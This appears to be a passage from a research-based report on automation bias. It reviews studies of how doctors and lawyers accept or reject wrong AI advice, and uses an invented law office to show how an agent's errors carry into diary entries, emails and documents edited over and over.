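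For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between those two rates. People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the steady software caught far fewer, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently whether the software was steady or not. They were able to do the job, but stopped doing it well when other tasks competed for their attention.

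People became about as complacent with steady software that missed almost half the faults as with steady software that missed one in eight. Consistency seems to have mattered more than accuracy, although the groups were so small that a difference could easily have gone undetected. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with steady software improved but never caught up with the others.

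These participants were not pilots, and they spent only two hours at the simulator. They were also reminded that the software could fail far more often than most supervisors are, since even the better software failed twice every ten minutes. The agent in the invented office makes 20 material errors in a month, and most of them are not apparent when they happen.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to show how fast vigilance fades. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the work, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct their confidence.

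Competing tasks can't be the only cause of automation bias. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it even when people had a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the *prevalence effect* and attributes it to systematic bias rather than random slips. A lawyer who finds a problem in only one lease out of fifty gets used to seeing none, so she is less likely to keep looking than if she found one in every five and expected another.

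This makes improvements in the software less helpful than they seem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that highly accurate output can be harder to verify, because people disproportionately miss the few errors that remain. Growth in volume can also cancel the gain. If the invented office tripled its work to 3,000 summaries a month while the agent's error rate halved to 1%, the agent would make 30 material errors a month instead of 20, and the lawyer would have to find them among three times as many files.

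### The effort of checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, links automation bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. It cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 online workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as coming from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and knew which were wrong. Half of the participants could move on after marking a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

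Participants who had to enter the correct value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But the effect was small, and they were no less accurate overall (they judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for the other group), because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Extra work therefore seems to discourage both justified and mistaken objections. If the lawyer in the invented office had to explain each rejection in writing, she would probably reject fewer good summaries as well as fewer bad ones. The experiment is a poor guide to how large that effect would be, though, because four of the seven figures that counted towards its results were wrong.

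The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of each screen. A lawyer knows her field better than these workers knew emissions accounting, but she has a similar problem. She can spot an impossible date by reading the summary, but she has to search the file to find a missing amendment.

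Beck and colleagues also found that participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through. The quality of the first three figures made no difference to how people treated the later ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that a good record leads people to trust a system, because three figures are a very short record compared with months of sound summaries.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's work to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

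### Time pressure and confident wording

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people check automated output less carefully. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice, and sometimes under a time limit. Time limits did not make the experts more likely to abandon a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one, but when they did so, their answers were further from the truth than those given without a limit. Rosbach and colleagues mention two earlier studies, one that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and one that found less.

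The pathologists always had the image in front of them, but the lawyer in the hypothetical office may not have time to open the lease, however suspicious she is.

A trainee who doesn't understand a clause often writes a muddled paragraph about it, so the supervisor knows to look again. An agent's summary can read as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, which removes that warning. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), fluent assistance leaves people feeling that they understand a subject well when they have learned the least. Explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone, but they can also increase over-reliance.

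Even explaining the software's weaknesses can make people trust it more. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants knew that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Hearing why it might make mistakes increased their trust in it. A note telling the lawyer that the agent sometimes overlooks amendments might therefore reassure her when she ought to check the file.

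### Shared responsibility

Suppose a paralegal looks over each lease summary before the lawyer signs it. Each may rely on the other to read the lease itself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a reviewer does not necessarily prevent it.

How much a second review helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But they still miss half if both overlook the same errors because errors are rare and they read identical summaries.

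What people are accountable for also matters. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task. A paralegal whose manager measures only how many summaries he forwards each day has a reason to forward them quickly.

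### What a check is worth

The causes so far concern attention and perception, but a lawyer can also have a financial reason not to check. Suppose that a proper check in the invented office costs $50 of the lawyer's time and catches 75% of material errors. A missed error costs the client $5,000. It costs the lawyer $1,000, through lost business and higher insurance premiums, for example. She charges a flat fee, so she bears the cost of checking. The expected value of one check is:

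error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error

With 2% of files wrong, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.75 × $5,000 = $75 to the client and 0.02 × 0.75 × $1,000 = $15 to the lawyer. The client would want her to do it, but each check costs her $50, so she loses $35 on average. Checking all 1,000 files would cost her $50,000 and catch 15 of the 20 errors, which would save her clients $75,000 and herself $15,000.

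| Files with a material error | Value of a check to the client | Value to the lawyer | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37.50 | $7.50 | $50 |
| 2% | $75 | $15 | $50 |
| 7% | $262.50 | $52.50 | $50 |

On these invented figures, a check is worthwhile for the client once more than about 1.3% of files are wrong, but for the lawyer only once more than about 6.7% are. Between those rates, her financial interest conflicts with her client's. Professional discipline and negligence claims narrow this gap by raising what an error costs her. If she had to bear the full $5,000, a check would be worth as much to her as to the client.

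The lawyer has less incentive to check a more accurate agent. At a 2% error rate, a missed error must cost her about $3,333 before a $50 check pays for itself ($50 ÷ 0.015). At 1%, it must cost her about $6,667. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a more formal analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

Weak incentives may explain some of the carelessness in experiments, but how much is less certain. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies without automation bias used experts doing work that suited them. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly.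 But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of money by offering some participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and accuracy did not improve. But the bonus was only £0.75, and participants may already have been doing their best.

Some institutions reward people for agreeing with software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors in the United States face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that assesses the risk of prescribing certain drugs. A doctor who prescribes outside its recommendations may attract attention as an "overprescriber". These professionals may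 follow the software even if they don't trust it.

### Is it irrational to check less?

At a 1% error rate, a $50 check in the invented example gains the client $37.50 and the lawyer $7.50, for a total of $45, which is less than the check costs. A client who understood these figures might reasonably prefer to save the $50, and it would be unfair to call the lawyer careless for agreeing. Some of what researchers call complacency may be a sensible use of limited time.

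But the argument depends on knowing the error rate, which she learns by checking. If she stops altogether, she can't tell when a software update has raised it from 1% to 4%, at which point a check would be worth $150 to the client. Some files also carry much higher stakes than the average. If a missed deadline would cost a particular tenant $50,000, checking his lease is worth $375 even at a 1% error rate. The calculation supports checking fewer routine files, provided that she keeps testing some of them and still checks those where a mistake would be expensive. A professional rule that requires review of every file would still apply.

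Jovchevski and colleagues accept that relying on a system can be rational, particularly when it performs much better than people on tasks that people can't verify or would take unreasonably long to assess. Their criticism depends on what the person does with evidence against the system. In *weak* automation bias, she follows the output without consulting contrary evidence that was readily accessible, which they regard as a form of negligence. In *strong* automation bias, she considers the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They call this deference, because she treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own.

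One objection is that an expert who is unsure of her own answer and has seen the software do well might be right to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, though he is not confident. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its data underrepresent people who do gig work, but he follows the rating because the software has usually been accurate.

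The example is persuasive because the officer knows of a weakness that applies to this applicant. Without that knowledge, it would be much harder to call him biased. An adviser that is right 98% of the time will sometimes mislead people who reasonably trust it, so one bad outcome can't show that they trusted it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that a single error need not change someone's overall confidence in a system. They are more concerned about people who repeatedly give up correct judgements for wrong output and never adjust their trust.

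Their moral argument applies directly to licensees. They argue that anyone making a decision that could do serious harm must be able to justify it with reasons that apply to the case. The system's usual accuracy is a reason to trust it, but it does not rebut evidence that the system was wrong this time. If the lawyer in the invented office reads the amendment the agent missed and still sends out the summary's date, the agent's good record is no excuse, because the client hired a lawyer so that someone would act on the amendment.

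In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made an identification and then received AI advice. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Making professionals more suspicious could therefore make some of their decisions worse. But these participants had formed a view before they saw the advice. The finding is less reassuring about a lawyer who never opens the lease, because she has no view of her own to defend.

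Whether a lawyer is to blame for not opening a lease amendment depends partly on her workload. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise, with reasonable effort, that it conflicts with the system's output. They also suggest that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias at all. An amendment in the same folder as the lease is accessible to a lawyer with 50 files a month, but it may not be if she has 1,000 files that each need 15 minutes. In that case, much of the blame belongs to whoever assigned her the files.

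## How often do professionals follow wrong automated advice?

Published figures range from about 7% to about 80%, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers count how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer. Others compare people who got wrong advice with people who got sound advice, and others count every answer that matched the software's mistake. Most of the evidence comes from doctors working on written cases or old scans, so their decisions couldn't affect a patient.

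### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Lahore asked 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation alongside their usual reference sources.

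The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group saw ChatGPT's original, error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

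In a trial later published in *NEJM AI*, physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

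The group with flawed advice still received sound recommendations in three cases. If the whole loss came from the other three, scores on each of those fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the planted errors. Those who read the flawed recommendations probably did worse than their group's average suggests.

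The trial measured how much worse physicians do when AI advice is sometimes wrong than when it is always right. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Some summaries misreport the comparison, including the newsletter AI-Rx, which calls the gap a "reduction from AI exposure".

The trial also had no untrained group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial therefore shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not how much their training helped. The researchers have since run a second trial to test whether a behavioural nudge reduces the effect.

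### Two measures of reliance

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study published in August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question without advice. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

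Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 corrected, 61 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept, 17 spoiled |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 kept, 6 spoiled |
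| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | All still wrong |

Wrong advice can therefore explain at most 17 of the 23 cases in which a correct answer was changed to a wrong one. In the other six, CORA's advice matched the physician's correct answer, and she changed it anyway.

Chanda and colleagues use two measures that look only at cases where the physician and the software disagreed and one of them was right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of needed corrections that the physician accepted:

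cases where she switched to the software's right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong and the software was right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that she resisted when her own answer was right:

cases where she kept her right answer ÷ cases where she was right and the software was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the software would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would have the opposite scores. These physicians accepted almost two-thirds of the corrections they needed. They resisted bad advice much better than someone who trusted the software blindly, but it still overturned their correct answers about a third of the time.

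The rise in accuracy can't all be credited to CORA. The physicians answered first alone and then with its help, and some might have corrected themselves just by thinking again. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) when they thought at least one cited passage supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they thought none did.

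These groups are so small that a single different decision would move the second figure by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, 79% to 100% for the first figure and 17% to 53% for the second, don't overlap, but neither percentage is precise enough to predict how physicians would behave in a clinic.

The cause is also uncertain. Chanda and colleagues relied on ratings that physicians gave the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and did not control how convincing the citations were. A physician who already doubted herself might read an ambiguous passage more generously and also be more likely to switch answers. An experiment could test whether the citations caused the switching by attaching good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers.

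Still, the physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians also adopted CORA's correct answer more often when they thought a citation supported it (93 of 121 cases) than when they didn't (17 of 50). The danger comes from passages that cover the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

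The same problem can arise with leases. In the invented law office, the summary with the wrong renewal deadline might cite clause 14 of the original lease, which does give 30 June. A lawyer who looks up the clause will find that date and feel that she has checked the summary, but an amendment in a separate document changed the deadline to 31 March.

### Pathology and the 7% figure

Rosbach and colleagues reported automation bias in about 7% of cases in their pathology experiment, far below the one-third in dermatology, but much of the difference comes from how they counted it.

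The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. They recorded automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong. They divided the number of these cases by the total number of AI-assisted estimates.

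That total includes images for which the AI was right and images that the expert had already misjudged, and automation bias in this sense was impossible in both situations. If all 28 experts estimated all 20 images, the 7% rate represents about 39 of 560 estimates, but bias could have occurred in only some of those 560. The same method would give a rate of only 2.3% for the dermatology study (17 ÷ 736), even though wrong advice overturned 35% of the correct answers it contradicted (17 ÷ 48).

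Suppose the lawyer in the invented office reads every lease and would have found all 20 of the agent's material errors on her own, but she defers to the summaries on seven of them. Her automation-bias rate is 0.7% if the office divides those seven by all 1,000 summaries and 35% if it divides them by the 20 that were wrong. The lower rate is the share of the month's output affected, and the higher one is how likely she is to be misled when a summary is wrong.

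The two-week gap may also have inflated the pathology figure. An expert who estimated 27% the first time could say 24% the second time without any influence from the AI. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happened.

The pathologists also often moved towards the AI's estimate without adopting it. On average, they gave it nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Moving halfway towards a wrong estimate can change a decision. For example, an expert who correctly puts a sample at 30% and sees an AI estimate of 10% might settle on 20%, which is below the threshold for the test. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

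### Mammography and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

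| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But they did not first read the scans without suggestions, so part of the gap between the two columns may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. The gap may therefore overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice.

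Sánchez adds that the suggestions did not come from a real system and were wrong far more often than suggestions from software in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

Experienced professionals seem to follow wrong advice less often, though studies disagree on how much less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 either way. But with so few readers, one unusually careful or careless person could change the result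 for a whole group.

Skilled readers can also lose more from automated advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an earlier study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. An average across all readers would have hidden this difference. The software helps a weak reader when its opinion is better than hers, but it can lead a strong reader to miss something she would have seen without it.

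All these experiments concern errors of commission except the one on marking software, which could also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes a clearer test of omission, in which ten National Health Service breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set, so that rate wouldn't be expected in a clinic. Still, the result suggests that supervisors who look closely only at what an agent flags may miss problems it overlooks.

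Some of this over-reliance may have little to do with automation. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. If that holds for lawyers, a supervisor who would accept a wrong date from the agent might also accept it from a trusted paralegal.

### Why the rates differ

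The four main studies differ in how often the advice was wrong, whether participants committed to an answer beforehand, and what the researchers counted.

| Study | Wrong advice | Unaided answer first? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial | 3 of 6 cases in one group | No | Scores 14.0 points lower than with sound advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | Yes, immediately before | 17 of 48 correct answers overturned |
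| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial detection errors in about half the images | Yes, two weeks before | Correct estimates overturned in 7% of all assisted estimates |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms after the first ten | No | 20–46% rated correctly when advice was wrong |

Average scores depend on how often the advice is wrong. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score on a case by 28 points, errors in half the cases lower her average by 14 points. Errors in 2% of cases, the rate in the invented office, would lower it by only about half a point, even though each error is just as harmful.

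Planting many errors in an experiment may also change how people behave, though this effect is harder to predict. A physician who notices two absurd recommendations in six cases has much more reason to distrust the rest than a lawyer who finds one bad summary in 50. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Such experiments could therefore underestimate how often professionals miss the occasional mistake of a reliable system. Researchers plant many errors because they need enough cases of wrong advice to analyze. At a 2% error rate, a physician who answered 16 questions would usually see no wrong advice.

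When participants answer before seeing the software's advice, they have a view to defend, and researchers know who was right to begin with. Without that first answer, researchers can't distinguish someone whom the software misled from someone who would have made the same mistake alone. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* classed an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. If 20 of 100 trainees would have chosen that answer anyway and the suggestion persuaded 15 more, this method would give a rate of 35%, although the software changed only 15 answers.

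A supervisor can't tell whether staff rely too much on software just from how often they change their answers after seeing its output, because that count includes good changes as well as bad ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then with AI, and changed 9.7% of their ratings. Their agreement with an expert panel improved modestly, so many of those changes were probably for the better.

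### When overriding the software does harm

Professionals can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. The half who could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

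GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians, but having access to it hardly helped them. They may have dismissed its advice when it contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test that. They also may never have received the answers that scored 92%, because they wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with a carefully developed prompt. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, so 92% doesn't mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly.

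The dermatology study gives more direct evidence of under-reliance, because everyone saw CORA's answer. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, more than three times the 17 cases where they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. The two failure rates were similar, at about 36% and 35%, but CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so under-reliance led to more wrong answers. If the physicians had accepted all of CORA's recommendations, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) instead of 608.

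This isn't a good reason for doctors to stop using their judgement. Chanda and colleagues chose only from questions for which CORA had rated its own search results as sufficient, fewer than half of the full set. The questions also came from existing, mostly public collections that might have been in the underlying model's training data. When the researchers tested the same model with CORA's search on case reports published after its training, it got 62.2% right. Those questions were open-ended and therefore harder, and no physicians answered them for comparison. Still, a doctor who had learned from the first set to accept every answer from CORA would have accepted many wrong answers on the second.

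Under-reliance matters more as software improves. The agent in the invented office produces 980 sound summaries a month and 20 with a material error. Suppose the lawyer catches 13 of the 20 but also introduces a material error into 1% of the sound ones, perhaps by restoring an old date that an amendment had changed. She removes 13 errors and adds about ten, so her clients gain little from her review. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and she still caught 65% of the errors, she would remove six or seven and add about ten. Clients would be better off without her changes, although they might still want her to find the errors and check each correction with a colleague.

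### From test cases to daily work

Test cases leave out much of what professionals do, because the researchers have already chosen the relevant facts and written them down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. Such studies can't measure how often doctors would notice that the software had failed to ask a question, a possible problem in the Utah pilot.

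Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and they face no patient complaint or disciplinary hearing if they get a case wrong. That may make them more or less careful than usual. The dermatology session lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so it could not show how participants would behave after a year of working with CORA or on their 40th case of the afternoon. Months of good results might make professionals less vigilant than any short experiment can show. But a doctor in practice can call a colleague or order another test, which the participants could not do.

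Large trials in real clinics are more encouraging, but they don't measure how often professionals follow wrong advice. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers.

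MASAI measured how well the whole arrangement worked but didn't report how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Its results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a tool that misleads people whenever it is wrong can still help overall if it is rarely wrong, though it may harm the patients whose scans it misreads.

A hospital trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments came closer to measuring reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content, which seems too strong. The comparison would probably reveal wholesale copying, but if a doctor copied one wrong statement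 in 50 cases, her notes would still look much like everyone else's.

### Lawyers, accountants and pharmacists

Few experiments measure how often lawyers, accountants or pharmacists follow wrong AI advice, and most of the figures that circulate about lawyers measure other things. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that commercial legal research tools give incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions, but this range describes the software, not how often lawyers follow its wrong answers. The paper also reports that a database of invented citations and similar failures has more than 2,293 entries. These show that lawyers and others file wrong output, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how many errors lawyers caught before filing.

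IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a report which found that dependence on machines was impairing lawyers' judgement, particularly among juniors. The finding is based on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms. These leaders may well notice a change in their juniors' work, but interviews can't establish how many errors those juniors accept or whether that number has risen.

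The nearest evidence for accounting is the experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions figures in company reports. The task resembled an audit, but the participants were online workers, not accountants.

The medical studies are a reasonable guide to how a lawyer decides what to believe when her own reading conflicts with the software's. If the lawyer in the invented office opens the lease and reads the amendment, she might reject a wrong date about as often as the dermatologists rejected a wrong answer, but the experiments don't show how often she would open the lease.

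## What changes when the software acts instead of advising?

In the medical experiments, nothing could happen until the doctor gave an answer. An agent can change records and contact people before anyone has looked at its work, so its supervisor has to watch what it does as well as what it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers who use coding agents, makes the same distinction and notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers.

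### From the lease file to the client's inbox

Suppose the invented law office lets its agent email each summary to the client as soon as it is ready, and the lawyer reviews the summaries afterwards. (California's rules on supervising agents would not allow this.) The agent's 20 or so steps might run like this:

| Steps | What the agent does | What the lawyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Finds the client's file, lists the documents, opens the lease and any amendments | Nothing |
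| 5–9 | Picks out the rent, dates and options, and works out which document prevails | Nothing |
| 10–14 | Drafts the summary, checks it against the lease, revises it and saves it | The final summary |
| 15–16 | Enters the deadlines in the office diary | Entries already made |
| 17–19 | Looks up the client's address, writes a covering email, attaches the summary | Nothing |
| 20 | Sends the email | A copy of an email already sent |

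The most important legal decision comes in steps 5–9, where she sees nothing. With a decision aid, she would have typed the diary entry and the email herself, and either task might have prompted her to ask where the date came from.

### Errors carry into later steps

If the agent opens the lease but overlooks the amendment, it can perform every later step correctly and still produce the wrong deadline. It copies 30 June accurately and states it clearly in the summary. Its own check finds no problem, because the lease does give 30 June. The diary and the email then repeat the wrong date, so a lawyer who compares them with the summary will find no discrepancy.

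Small error rates also add up over many steps. Suppose each step is right 99.9% of the time, the steps fail independently, and any failure spoils the file. The share of faulty files is then:

1 − 0.999^(number of steps)

An agent that fails at one step in 1,000 will fail on about 2% of 20-step files, or 20 files in 1,000, which is the rate in the invented office. Over 100 steps, the rate rises to about 9.5%, or 95 files in 1,000. To keep a 100-step task at 2%, the agent would need to be right 99.98% of the time at each step, or fail at only one step in 5,000. A licensee who hears that an agent is "99.9% accurate" should therefore ask whether the figure applies to each step or to each finished file.

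Real steps are not independent. A badly scanned lease may cause several failures in the same file, so the same number of failures would spoil fewer files than the formula predicts. The agent may also correct its earlier mistakes. But accuracy per step could fall as a task gets longer, which would spoil more files than the formula predicts.

### Damage from repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), measures how errors build up when a model repeatedly edits the same document. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. They gave a model an instruction, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by expense type, and then told it to reverse the change. A perfect model would recover the original, so they counted any difference in meaning as damage. They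 ran this pair of edits ten times, for 20 edits in all, each in a fresh session where the model had only the current version to work from.

The three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end. The average for all 19 models was 50%. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code made their results slightly worse.

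Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from a few bad rounds, each of which lowered the score by at least ten percentage points. The three leading models still scored 94–97% after the first two edits, so a supervisor who found an early version sound would have learned little about the later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted material, whereas the strongest mostly left it in place but made it wrong, which can be harder for a reviewer to spot. A lawyer may notice that a summary has no section on rent but miss an altered rent figure.

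Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test behind the 25% figure as a deliberate stress test with little human checking, and says that commercial systems can add safeguards. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would spoil a lease summary. Models are also improving quickly, with OpenAI's rising from 14.7% to 71.5% on the test in 16 months. The study is more relevant to a document that the agent updates every month, such as a schedule of all the leases a client holds, than to the summaries, which the invented agent writes once and revises a little.

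### How a caveat disappears

Sometimes the agent does notice a problem, but the warning is lost as it rewrites the text. Suppose the invented agent finds the amendment but cannot read the scan. Its successive versions might be:

- **Working notes:** Renewal notice due 30 June under clause 14. A later amendment is in the file, but the scan is unreadable.
- **Summary:** Renewal notice due 30 June, subject to any amendment.
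- **Diary:** 30 June, renewal notice due.
- **Email:** You have until 30 June to renew.

Each change is easy to defend, since diary entries are short and clients prefer plain sentences. But a known problem already reads like a routine qualification in the summary, and the email omits it. A paralegal might make the same cuts, though he would probably remember the unreadable scan if the lawyer asked about the date.

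An agent may have no such memory. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes how an agent can lose its own earlier reasoning when the system compresses the record of a long task. The same thing can happen when one agent passes work to another. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested models that inherited an outdated note. Strong models did well if they also received the current note, but when they received only the outdated one, every model tended to follow it, with reliance rates of 69–97%. A better model would therefore not solve the problem in the invented office. The warning has to stay with the date, for instance in a required diary field for documents that the agent could not read.

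### Actions that cannot be undone

The lawyer can correct a diary entry if she finds the mistake before the real deadline. She can correct a wrong email by sending another, but by then the client may have told his landlord that he will decide in May. If the agent sends the summary to the wrong client, she cannot make the information confidential again.

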